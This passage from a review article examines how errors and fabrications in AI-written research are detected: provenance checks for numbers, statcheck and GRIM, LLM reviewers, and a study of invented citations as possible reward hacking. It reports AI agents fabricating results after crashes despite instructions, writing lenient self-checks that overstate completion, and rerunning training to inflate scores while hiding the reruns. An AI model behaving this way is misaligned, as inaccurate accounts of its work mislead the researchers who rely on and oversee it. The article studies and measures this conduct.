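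Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues used the revised labels to compare automated checkers. The approximate rates below follow from the accuracy, precision and recall they reported.

| Checker | Unsupported claims passed | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, which reads search-result snippets | About 20% | 59% |
| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | 70–80% | 1% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5, the team's own agent | About 20% | 8% |

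SAFE tends to reject a claim whenever its search finds no direct match, while GPT-Researcher accepts evidence that is merely on the same topic. DeepFact-Eval reads the retrieved documents and asks follow-up questions about details, which probably accounts for much of its advantage. But three agents' arguments had persuaded the experts to revise their labels, and two of those agents were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so the labels may favor its way of reasoning.

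Checking claims thoroughly is expensive. With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim and was 83.4% accurate, so checking a report with 200 claims would cost over $230. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowered the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3%.

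## Misattributed numbers in papers written by AI agents

When a paper reports new experiments, the source for its numbers is the record of those experiments. AI research agents usually leave their code, logs and result files in one working directory, so a checker can look up each number in the files it should have come from.

### 135 papers by nine agents

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. This produced 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine leading AI agents each attempted all 15. For each problem, the agent received the original paper, code and data, and had to submit a new paper with its own code and logs. The instructions included rules of conduct, one of which was that every number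 in the paper must trace to a log entry.

An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each of the 135 submissions four times against criteria grouped into three gates: integrity, completeness and the standard set by the scientist. Only 21 submissions passed the integrity gate. One of the 21 was also complete, and no submission met the scientist's standard. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4. No submission from the other six agents passed the integrity gate.

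To pass the integrity check, a submission must meet every one of its integrity criteria, about 18 on average. An agent with a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would pass about 15% of the time ($0.9^{18} \approx 0.15$). Opus 5.5 met 90.4% of its criteria and passed on 4 papers out of 15. A failed integrity check can therefore mean anything from one wrong detail to an experiment that was never run.

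The most common problems were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85), and claims of work the agent had not done (68). Many submissions had more than one of these. Only two presented hard-coded values as computed results.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues broke down the judge's verdicts by criterion. Papers failed the criteria on whether the paper matched the code 52% of the time, and those on whether numbers could be traced 38%. In typical cases, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

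An agent's own checks can miss such gaps. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch program included only one setting. The agent then built a completion check from the launch program's list instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though the agent had never scheduled four planned experiments. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found overly lenient self-checking in 58.

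### Real numbers in the wrong place

To find out where unsupported numbers come from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues sampled 18 submissions, one of which had no usable numbers, and labelled 256 numbers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. The annotators traced 158 of the other 211 to the right result. They found another 47 in the agent's files, but only for a different experiment, metric or run, and found no source for the remaining 6.

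Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) had the wrong source. The sample deliberately included many numbers that the team's automated checker had certified. Reweighting to correct for this lowers the share to 81%.

| What the paper reports | Where the value occurs in the files |
|---|---|
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The result of the unconstrained baseline |
| A relative error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | A standard deviation from a different run |
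| An error of 0.144 for a control using raw input | The mean error of a learned encoder |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A timing line that reads 1.57 seconds |

The first three rows look like mix-ups between related results. In the last row, an agent is unlikely to have mistaken a timing for an overhead multiplier, so the 1.57 probably came from somewhere else and matched the timing by coincidence.

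Numbers often match something in these directories by coincidence. The team changed numbers from the papers by seven units in the last decimal place, for example from 0.4583 to 0.4590. The altered values were all wrong, but 88% of them still matched something in the agent's files. If an agent had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, and invented numbers matched as often as the altered ones, about 47 would still have appeared in the files.

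The annotators found the same number. The 89% therefore can't show that agents did the work and then mislabelled the results, although Alfaqeeh and colleagues interpret it that way. Individual cases, such as a baseline's score given for the proposed method, are better evidence of mix-ups, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 47 are that convincing.

A presence check accepts both misattributed numbers and numbers that match only by coincidence. It accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers, including at least three of the six that had no source.

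### How the provenance check works

The team's provenance check uses fixed rules and no language model. It first extracts every number that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It records the words around each number or, for numbers in tables, the row label, column header and caption. It skips whole numbers because most are counts, indices or years, so it never examines the 400 rounds of training or the ten repetitions that the judge objected to.

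The check uses only program-written result files as evidence. It ignores the paper's text, the agent's notes and the code, because a number can appear in any of them without an experiment having produced it. Each value in a result file has a label, such as a column header or the text of a log line.

The first test is whether a value in the files rounds to the reported number. If the paper reports $v$ to $d$ decimal places and the file contains $u$, they match when

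$$|\lambda u - v| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10^{-d}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1, or for percentages either 1 or 100, so that 8.04% matches 0.0804. This step alone is a presence check.

The second test compares words. Let $C$ be the set of content words around the number in the paper and $E$ the set of words in the label and file path of a matching value. The score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.$$

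Suppose a sentence has eight content words and a label has five. If they share one word, they have 12 different words between them and the score is $1/\sqrt{96}$, or about 0.10. If they share two, the score is $2/\sqrt{88}$, or about 0.21. The threshold is 0.12, so in this example they need to share at least two words. The check uses the highest score among the matching values, excluding bulk data such as long arrays.

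The third test guards against luck. The check creates ten decoys by moving the number up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in the last decimal place. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. Each decoy keeps the surrounding words and goes through the same matching and scoring. Then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys that score at least as high as the real number}}{11}.$$

The check certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and $p$ is at most 0.1. If no decoy scores as high, $p$ is 1/11, or about 0.09. If one does, $p$ is 2/11, or about 0.18, and the number fails. A number that matches a value but fails the second or third test is labeled "unattributed", and one that matches nothing outside the bulk data is labeled "untraced".

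One paper in the sample reports that the half-chain entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. Two values in the files match this number. The better match is 0.87487, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38. No decoy scores as high, so the check certifies the number. The annotators also judged it traceable.

Another paper reports that an encoder obtains 0.1000. A presence check accepts this number because it matches 24 entries in the files. The attribution check leaves it unattributed because the best-scoring entry, a configuration setting, scores 0.11, which is 0.01 too low. This result is correct, since the annotators labelled the number as having the wrong source. If the entry had scored slightly higher, the number might have passed the decoy test too, because settings tend to be round numbers and few files would contain 0.0998 or 0.1002 as a setting.

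### What the check accepts and what it misses

Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared several ways of checking the 211 labelled numbers.

| Check | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) | Traceable numbers not accepted (of 158) |
|---|---|---|
| Presence check | 50 (94%) | 0 |
| Word score without decoys | 8 (15%) | 63 (40%) |
| Full provenance check | 7 (13%) | 80 (51%) |
| LLM verifier | 19 (36%) | About 5% |

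The full check certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them (92%) were traceable. The team fixed the thresholds before labelling anything, so it could not have tuned them to the labels.

Adding the decoys matters more for numbers with no basis at all than for other unsupported numbers. The word score alone certified 18.9% of the deliberately altered values, and the full check certified 1.3%. Among the other numbers, adding the decoys hardly seems worthwhile, since it stopped one more unsupported number and rejected 17 good ones.

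The check's bigger weakness is that it certifies so few numbers. After reweighting, it certified about 23 of every 100 numbers in the held-out sample, which the team drew after it finished developing the check. About 22 of those 23 were traceable, but so were about 44 (57%) of the 77 it did not certify. An editor who treated every uncertified number as an error would be wrong more often than right. In the earlier development sample, 72% of the uncertified numbers were traceable.

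These figures also imply that about a third of the numbers in the held-out papers were unsupported. The rate across the whole benchmark may be lower, because the held-out sample has no paper by GPT-6 Astra, the agent that did best on integrity. The team had drawn one, but the checker had not finished processing it.

The team examined 37 traceable numbers that the check had missed. In 13 cases, the check found the right value but scored it just below the threshold, usually because the sentence reported several numbers. In 6, neighbouring values in a dense grid of results matched equally well. In the other 18, a different entry scored higher, often a log line or one with a generic label. When the team replaced the word-based score with a standard measure of similarity in meaning, the check certified 21 numbers instead of 57 at about the same precision. This is probably because such measures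 don't clearly distinguish labels for a mean from labels for a standard deviation.

The LLM verifier, Claude Opus 5.5, has the opposite weakness. It received the annotators' written guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries from the files. It recognized about 95% of the traceable numbers and rejected all six that had no source. But it accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones, nearly three times as many unsupported numbers as the provenance check accepted. Apparently, it often accepted a number because a related run had a similar-looking result.

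The two methods work better together. Among 129 numbers that the team had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. The verifier alone accepted another 50, of which 40 were traceable. It would be reasonable to accept the numbers that both methods accept and have a person check the rest, starting with those that both reject.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also suggest having software insert numbers into the paper directly from the result files. This would prevent copying errors and make papers easier to check, but the software can still insert the wrong entry.

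The labels are a weak point because both annotators belong to the research team. They agreed closely on the 48 numbers that both labelled, with a kappa of 0.89, up from 0.75 before the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules. The second annotator had independently chosen the revised label each time. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, 15 labels stayed the same and the other five moved towards "wrong source". The development labels may therefore be too generous, which would put the true precision somewhat below 92%.

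### Differences between agents and between judges

The team also ran the check on 99 of the 135 submissions. Most of the others were too large to store or took too long to process. On average, the check certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8–17% for each of the other seven agents.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the two OpenAI agents' numbers are more traceable, not just easier for the software to match. Their evidence is that the check certified about half of the traceable numbers in the labelled sample, both for Sol and for the other agents combined. But this doesn't fit the result for Astra's papers, where the check certified 76% of the numbers. At its usual precision, the check must have found at least about 70% of Astra's traceable numbers, even if every number in those papers were traceable. Across all agents, it finds about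 a third.

The sampling probably explains why the agents have equal rates in the labelled sample. The team aimed for about 40% certified numbers from each paper, whatever their true share, which pulls the agents' rates together. Some of the gap between agents therefore probably comes from how clearly they label their results. Clear labels are useful in themselves because they let others check the work.

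Claude Opus 5.5's checked submissions met about 93% of the judge's integrity criteria, almost the same as Sol's, but the provenance check certified only 14% of their numbers. The judge has between two and three criteria per submission on the traceability of numbers, while the check examined about 150 numbers in each of Opus 5.5's papers. An agent could therefore meet the judge's criteria by getting the headline figures right and still leave most of the others untraceable. The team treats this explanation as a hypothesis because some of the uncertified numbers it read by hand were traceable but appeared in sentences crowded with other numbers.

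The benchmark's judge is the same model as its best-scoring agent, so it may favour that agent's submissions. To test this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same instructions and criteria. OpenAI's agents still had the fewest integrity failures, followed by Anthropic's and then the open-weight models. However, Claude passed 12 of the 30 submissions on integrity, while the original judge had passed 6. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, though the difference between groups was not statistically significant.

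Some of the disagreement between the judges may be noise. The second judge passed seven submissions that the first had failed and failed one that the first had passed. If both were equally strict, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The second judge graded 26 of the 30 submissions only once. When Lee and colleagues ran each judge four times on 52 submissions, GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 87% of them, and Opus 5.5 did so for 69%. The 21 passes out of 135 come from one judge, and another could plausibly pass twice as many.

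The scientists' reviews don't resolve this. Their views on whether each paper in a sample had achieved its goal matched the judge's on all 41 points, but the questions they answered did not involve comparing the numbers with the files.

### Results from experiments that never ran

An earlier benchmark, *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), found something closer to plain fabrication. The coding agent Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted ten machine-learning tasks. In eight of them, according to the benchmark's LLM judge, it reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data. In the logs, the agent tended to generate simulated results when a program crashed or a software component was missing, even when explicitly instructed not to fabricate results.

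This is consistent with the finding that most unsupported numbers exist in the files, because Chen and colleagues counted whole tasks, while *Into the Unknown* counted individual numbers. Chen and colleagues also tested a model more than a year older than the agents in *Into the Unknown*, and newer models have probably improved. They used only ten tasks, so the older agent's true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

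A check may also not distinguish the two kinds of error. Suppose an experiment crashes, and the agent writes a script that saves random numbers under the label "accuracy". The paper then reports an accuracy that matches the file in both value and label. A provenance check would probably certify it, because the check tests whether the paper agrees with the record, not whether the record came from a real experiment. Some of the 158 "traceable" numbers could be of this kind, though the judge's criterion on hard-coded values failed only about 1% of the time.

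To catch a misattributed number, somebody has to read the code or notice that the result is implausible. The human reviewers for Chen and colleagues caught some cases because the results looked implausible. One reviewer pointed out that random sampling should score about 0.5, but the paper gave 0.65. The LLM judge, which could also read the code and logs, found more cases than the reviewers did.

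### The best of many runs

A number can come from a real experiment and be labeled correctly but still mislead because of how the agent chose it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an example from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a way of training language models that would beat a strong baseline. Their improvement was compared with that of a recent method by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

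Fable 5 and Sol both struggled to make progress, and they reran nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the metrics, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. The transcripts show both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores.

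The inflation is easy to estimate. Suppose that a method has no effect, and that scores vary from run to run with a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score is

$$\mu + 1.16\,\sigma \ \text{ for 5 runs}, \qquad \mu + 1.54\,\sigma \ \text{ for 10}, \qquad \mu + 1.87\,\sigma \ \text{ for 20}.$$

If the baseline averages 60% and runs have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of ten runs of a method with no effect will average about 61.5%. Compared with the baseline's average, that looks like a gain of 1.5 points.

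Nobody has reported running the provenance check on these write-ups, but its formulas would pass the 61.5% figure, because the number is in the result files and belongs to the method, metric and run that the paper names. Consistency tests such as statcheck and GRIM would not flag it either, because the error is that the paper leaves out other runs.

In InnovationEval, the selection made a large difference. Fable 5 claimed an improvement in its write-up, but Owen and Bye found none. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training considerably. After adjusting for the slowdown and counting only legitimate gains, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%.

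Omitting a source can also defeat a citation check. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human method during training, got the highest score by partly reimplementing it. Its write-up did not mention the human method, so a reference checker would have had no citation to check.

Two models on one task are too small a sample to show how common selective reporting is. *Into the Unknown* includes criteria for it, and agents failed them in only about 5% of cases. Selective reporting may be rarer there because in about half of the problems the agent explores a question instead of trying to beat a score. The judge may also miss it, because the files can show that an agent ran something ten times but not why, and if each run overwrites the last, they don't even show the number of runs. Owen and Bye, by contrast, could read the models' reasoning in the transcripts.

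If the logs are complete, a simple check could compare the number of runs in them with the number disclosed in the paper. A more reliable test is to repeat the chosen configuration several times with new random seeds and report the average, but each repetition takes as much computing as the original run. In the example above, the average would fall back to about 60%.

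## Slightly altered numbers, consistency tests and automated verifiers

Most published papers come without the result files that a provenance check needs. Software can still test whether a paper's numbers are consistent with each other, and a language model can compare them with a source. Both methods catch many wrong numbers, but they are least reliable when the wrong number is a possible or real result.

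### Recomputing p-values

Psychology papers usually report a statistical test as three numbers. The test statistic measures how strongly the data depart from "no effect", and the degrees of freedom reflect the sample size. The p-value is the probability of a departure at least that large if there were no effect. The first two numbers determine the p-value, so a program can recompute it.

The program statcheck converts an article to plain text, finds results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association (APA), recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one. It also allows for rounding. For example, it accepts the result "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". A t of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, but the unrounded t could be as high as 2.05, which gives a p-value just under .05.

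Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 258,105 p-values from 16,695 articles. Statcheck found at least one inconsistent p-value in 49.6% of the articles. In 12.9%, at least one error moved a result across the usual .05 threshold for significance. The rates per p-value were lower, at 9.7% and 1.4%, because a typical article reported 11 tests. Human authors made all these errors, so an inconsistent p-value in a new paper is weak evidence that a model wrote it.

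Statcheck raises few false alarms. In a comparison with a manual check of 49 articles, it flagged 56 of the 775 results it could read. Eleven of those flags, about 1.5% of the sound results, were mistaken because the authors had properly adjusted the p-values for multiple tests. Another 11 were for "p = .000", which is impossible but usually means a very small number. However, statcheck read only 67.5% of the results extracted by hand. It skips most tables and any result that departs from APA style, which few journals outside psychology use.

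Whether statcheck catches an altered number depends on how far the change moves the p-value. If an author types F(2, 56) = 1.203 instead of 12.03 and reports p < .001, the program flags the result. But if the correct result is t(37) = 4.93, p < .001, and a model changes 4.93 to 4.39, the error passes, because any t above about 3.6 gives a p-value below .001. A complete result copied from another experiment also passes, because its test statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value still agree.

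### Means that cannot occur

Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, describe a test that needs only a mean and a sample size. If every answer is a whole number, the answers must add up to a whole number. For a mean $M$ printed to two decimal places and a sample of $N$ people, there must be a whole number in the interval

$$\big[(M-0.005)\,N,\ (M+0.005)\,N\big).$$

Suppose that 28 people rate a statement in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a paper reports their mean as 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 would give a mean of 5.18, and a total of 146 would give 5.21, so a mean of 5.19 is impossible.

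Suppose the true mean is 5.18 and a model writes 5.21. The new interval runs from 145.74 to 146.02, which includes 146, so the wrong mean passes. In a group of 28, possible means are three or four hundredths apart. GRIM therefore catches every slip of one or two hundredths but misses any error that lands on another possible mean, such as the same group's true mean on a different question.

The test also catches fewer errors as samples grow. If a typing error makes a mean's two decimals random, the mean still passes about 28% of the time with 28 people and 75% of the time with 75. With 100 or more people, every two-decimal mean is possible. A percentage with one decimal place is testable for samples of up to about 1,000, so GRIM could check a model's reported accuracy on a test of 500 questions, but not on one of 5,000.

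Brown and Heathers examined 260 psychology articles, of which 71 had suitable data, and 36 of those 71 contained at least one apparently impossible mean. The researchers obtained the data for nine articles and confirmed an error in all nine.

False alarms arise when someone applies the test to the wrong kind of number. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) gives the example of studies on whether men respond to the scent of sexually aroused women. A critic assumed that each man had given one rating per odour, but the published scores averaged two or three ratings, so some of the "impossible" means were possible. The 5.19 above would also be possible if each person's score averaged three ratings, because 436 divided by 84 rounds to 5.19. Ages can also cause false alarms, because some researchers record them in fractions of a year.

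### Language models as reviewers

A language model can look for contradictions that have no fixed format, such as an abstract and a results section that give different values. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 15 recent astrophysics preprints and 15 in machine learning, then asked AI reviewers to assess them. The numerical errors ranged from a changed second decimal place in the abstract to percentages that added up to more than 100. The citation errors included misquoted values from other papers, wrongly credited methods and reversed conclusions.

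| Reviewer, on the astrophysics papers | Numerical errors caught | Citation errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 80.0% | 22.2% |
| Skepthical, the team's own system | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 91.1% | 26.7% |

Each column covers about 45 errors, so small differences mean little. Claude Code did best on numerical errors by writing and running short programs to check the arithmetic. Gemini's score on numerical errors rose from 13.3% to 57.8% with a detailed prompt.

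Every reviewer in the table found fewer citation errors than numerical ones. The numerical errors conflicted with something in the same paper, while a misquoted value may conflict only with the cited paper. Skepthical was the only system that always had to retrieve the cited papers, but it missed more than half of the citation errors. Its advantage in finding citation errors disappeared on the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the other models had already been trained on that literature.

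### Altered claims with the evidence supplied

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) gave each model the right evidence so that it didn't have to find it. They took claims that fact-checkers had already judged, such as one about the US unemployment rate in February 2020, and altered the numbers in six ways. Any of the six can make a true claim false. Three also have versions that leave it true, such as writing "3.5%" as "three point five percent", which test whether a model rejects a claim only because its wording has changed.

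The table shows how often models rejected false claims made by altering true ones. The last column is for Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Aarnes and Setty trained on altered claims.

| Alteration | Example | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Trained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in words | 3.5% becomes thirty-five percent | 86.1% | 86.1% | 96.3% |
| Approximation | 50 becomes about 5 | 92.7% | 92.0% | 95.7% |
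| Range | 30 million becomes 10–15 million | 93.4% | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| Random replacement | 12 becomes 47 | 90.1% | 92.1% | 99.5% |
| Negative number | 5% becomes −5% | 39.2% | 53.9% | 98.1% |
| Masking | 3.5% becomes #### | 17.0% | 19.6% | 100% |
| All six | | 74.0% | 73.9% | 97.7% |

Another version of the small model, which had seen only altered claims in training, reached 98.7%.

The two commercial models' overall scores are low mainly because of masking and negative numbers. Both models caught about 90% of the other false claims. Masking is a poor test of how models handle wrong numbers, because a masked claim contains no number. A stray minus sign is a more realistic error, but only 52 claims had one.

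An earlier study, *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025), found the same pattern. Masking and negative numbers did the most harm, while random replacements and ranges did the least. GPT-5 rejected 20% of the masked claims and 33% of the negative ones, compared with 86–94% for the other four types. The reasoning of two other models helps explain why, since they often filled in a masked number from the evidence or dismissed a minus sign as a typing error. One treated $330,000 as a minor departure from $300,000.

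A 90% catch rate is also less impressive given the false alarms. GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 22% of the unaltered true claims, and Gemini rejected 25%. Showing a model examples of altered claims can increase false alarms. In the earlier study, such examples raised one Gemini version's score on negative numbers from 59% to 88%, but they also raised its rejection rate for unaltered true claims from 28% to 37%.

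Training helped with both problems, but only when it included altered claims. The trained model in the table rejected 7% of the unaltered true claims. When Aarnes and Setty trained the same model only on unaltered claims, it caught 8.7% of the altered ones, down from 62.8% before training. It had apparently learned to accept claims that resembled the evidence.

Even the successful training had a side effect. Aarnes and Setty tested the model on pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after an editor corrected a number. The model accepted a claim that the sentence contradicted in 31.5% of the pairs, up from 8.4% before training. For example, it judged that "$24.9 million" supported a claim of "more than $25 million". Training on both kinds of change fixed this and gave accuracy above 98% on each test.

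These results apply only partly to scientific text. Aarnes and Setty did not test scientific papers, where the relevant value may be in a dense table and a verifier must also find the right passage. Most of their alterations were large. In the earlier study, the smallest planned change was 10%, whereas replacing 5.18 with 5.21 changes the value by 0.6%. None of the six methods deliberately replaced a number with another from the same evidence.

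### Wrong numbers in data taken from papers

That last gap matters because models often make this kind of mistake. The best evidence comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers copy results from many studies into one table. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2024 extract data from 36 studies on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each model had to fill in 208 cells on outcomes, such as the number of deaths in each group. The table shows the errors from the first session with the standard prompt, as shares of the 208 cells.

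| Model | Missing | Incorrect | Fabricated | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62 (29.8%) | 11 (5.3%) | 2 (1.0%) | 2 (1.0%) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26 (12.5%) | 1 (0.5%) | 2 (1.0%) | 2 (1.0%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 136 (65.4%) | 5 (2.4%) | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.5%) |

Values counted as "incorrect" include those for the wrong patients, treatment group or time point. A presence check would pass most of these, and would have nothing to check in an empty cell. It would probably catch only the one or two fabricated values per model.

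Other studies also find that omissions are the most common error. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, classified over 22,000 errors, of which 87.8% were missing fields and 10.3% were incorrect values. One model gave a control group's size as 32 instead of 17. Most of the wrong information inserted by the chatbot in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* came from elsewhere in the paper it was reading. For instance, it sometimes gave the number of participants at the start of a study as the number at follow-up.

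Newer models still confuse one result with another. *EviStreams* (Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on clinical studies and examined 1,003 cases where the models disagreed with data that human reviewers had extracted. The team attributed 298 of these to the models, of which 138 were omissions and 160 were mix-ups, such as a value from the wrong treatment group, time point or column. They did not need a category for invented numbers. These counts are not error rates, because the team deliberately chose many of the studies for their low scores.

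The human data had nearly as many errors. In about 27% of the disagreements, the reviewers' entry was wrong, blank or marked "not reported" when the paper did report the value. A verifier that treats such data as the truth would flag correct numbers as wrong.

A model asked to check an extracted table may not catch the mix-ups either. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in data from ten sources and had a model review it. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed all 40 cells affected by swapped rows or columns, and cited page numbers to support the wrong entries. This was one small test of an older model.

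## Fabricated citations when answers are rewarded for looking sourced

The checks discussed so far run on finished text, but a check can also affect what a model writes if the model is trained to pass it. In the weakest check, an evaluator sees that an answer has citations but doesn't look them up, and so gives an invented reference as much credit as a real one.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether language models invent references because they are rewarded for answers that look sourced. Naboulsi filed the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model, and concluded "possibly, but not proven".

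### Questions with known, obscure and non-existent sources

The study uses 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, medicine and a broad set of academic fields. In each domain, 100 questions have a well-known source and 100 have an obscure one, typically cited between 2 and 49 times. The other 100 ask about something no real source covers, so any citation offered for them is wrong.

A model that can't recall an obscure paper is in much the same position as one asked an unanswerable question, so if it invented references only because it couldn't give a real one, it should do so about equally often in both cases. Naboulsi predicted that if models had learned to invent references because they were rewarded for it, training would increase fabrication most on questions about obscure papers, where a source exists but the model is unlikely to know it.

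The models come from three open series: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each series has a saved version, or checkpoint, from every stage of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers, and preference optimization steers it towards answers that evaluators preferred. A final stage, which for Tülu 3 is reinforcement learning, produces the released model. Everything after the base model is called post-training.

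Each of the 12 checkpoints answered every question from memory under four prompts:

- the question alone
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations
- the question with a note that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation
- the question with a request for at least three substantive paragraphs, without any mention of sources

This produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. Software looked up the citations in bibliographic and legal databases, and an LLM judge with web search reviewed those the databases did not confirm. An answer counts as fabricated if it contains at least one fabricated citation, so an answer with no citations counts as clean.

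### More citations, and more invented ones

On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the final stage. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, and with all fifteen included, the estimates rise from 8.1% to 44.8%.

The low starting figure is misleading, because base models rarely cite anything. The table covers all questions and prompts.

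| Series | Answers with citations, base → final | Answers with a fabricated citation, base → final | Fabricated, as a share of answers with citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.3% → 80.3% | 9.4% → 52.8% | 44% → 66% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 18.7% → 84.2% | 9.0% → 40.7% | 49% → 48% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.3% → 76.3% | 3.3% → 48.9% | 64% → 64% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and is not in the paper; it leaves out the few answers whose citations nobody could verify. In two of the three series, an answer with citations was about as likely to contain a fabricated one before post-training as after it. In the third, the final model also cited more works per answer (1.8 instead of 1.2), which gave it more chances to invent one. The comparison is rough because the base and final models did not cite in response to the same questions and prompts. But it suggests that post-training mainly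 taught these models to cite, and that the fabrications came with the extra citations.

Between 60% and 68% of the rise in each series occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model by imitation, without a reward. Preference optimization, which could reward answers for looking sourced, added another 12 to 16 percentage points, and the final stage added almost nothing.

Extra citations can't explain every kind of error that becomes more common with post-training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested the same Tülu 3 8B series on answers of about three tokens. Confident errors rose from 0.28% in the base model to 1.16% after supervised fine-tuning and 2.79% at a later stage. These errors are much rarer, though, and don't involve citations.

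### What happens when the prompt asks for sources

Naboulsi's strongest result comes from changing only the prompt. For the twelve original checkpoints, the estimated shares of answers with a fabricated citation were:

| | Question alone | With a request for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The 39.5-point rise in post-trained models and the 8.3-point fall in base models differ by 47.8 points. With fifteen checkpoints, the difference is 41.5 points. The rise is almost the same in both analyses, but the fall nearly disappears because the added base model, Qwen2.5-72B, went from 47.8% to 71.7% when asked for citations. Naboulsi does not know why it behaves like a post-trained model. The other base models mostly stopped citing when asked for sources, so their fall doesn't show that they were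 more careful.

Answer length is not the main reason that requests for citations lead to fabricated ones, though such requests may produce longer answers with more room for references. When the prompt asked for three paragraphs, the post-trained models fabricated citations in 45.5% of their answers, about 28 percentage points less than when it asked for citations.

The number of citations probably matters more. The prompt asks for at least two, and an answer counts as fabricated if even one is invented, including when the model knows one suitable source and makes up the other. This may be why the request raised fabrication even on questions with a well-known source, from 16% to 45% across all twelve checkpoints. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, the effect of the request was much smaller but did not disappear.

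The note about uncertainty instead lowered fabrication across the twelve checkpoints, from 55% to 14% on unanswerable questions and from 29% to 8% on obscure ones. It also cut total citations by nearly half and presumably removed some real ones. Still, one added sentence prevented most of the fabrications, so the models did not invent references simply because they lacked the right ones.

### Whether evaluators prefer answers with more citations

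The reward-hacking explanation requires an evaluator that favours such answers. To show that one is plausible, Naboulsi built a simple preference model that uses only the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author names and venues look. The model was trained on Tülu 3 answers, half from base models and half from post-trained ones. On 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, it preferred the post-trained answer 86% of the time.

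This model appears to have learned which Tülu 3 answers were post-trained, rather than learning from anyone's ratings of quality, and then to have recognized the same traits in OLMo 2. The 86% shows that citation count separates the two kinds of answer very well, and that an evaluator who counted citations would choose the model that fabricates more. It does not show that such an evaluator took part in the training.

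Naboulsi concludes that the preference model responds to the number of citations and not to how scholarly they look, because its preference fell to 51.6% when both answers had equally many. But it scored 856 of those 904 pairs as ties, and each tie counts as half a win:

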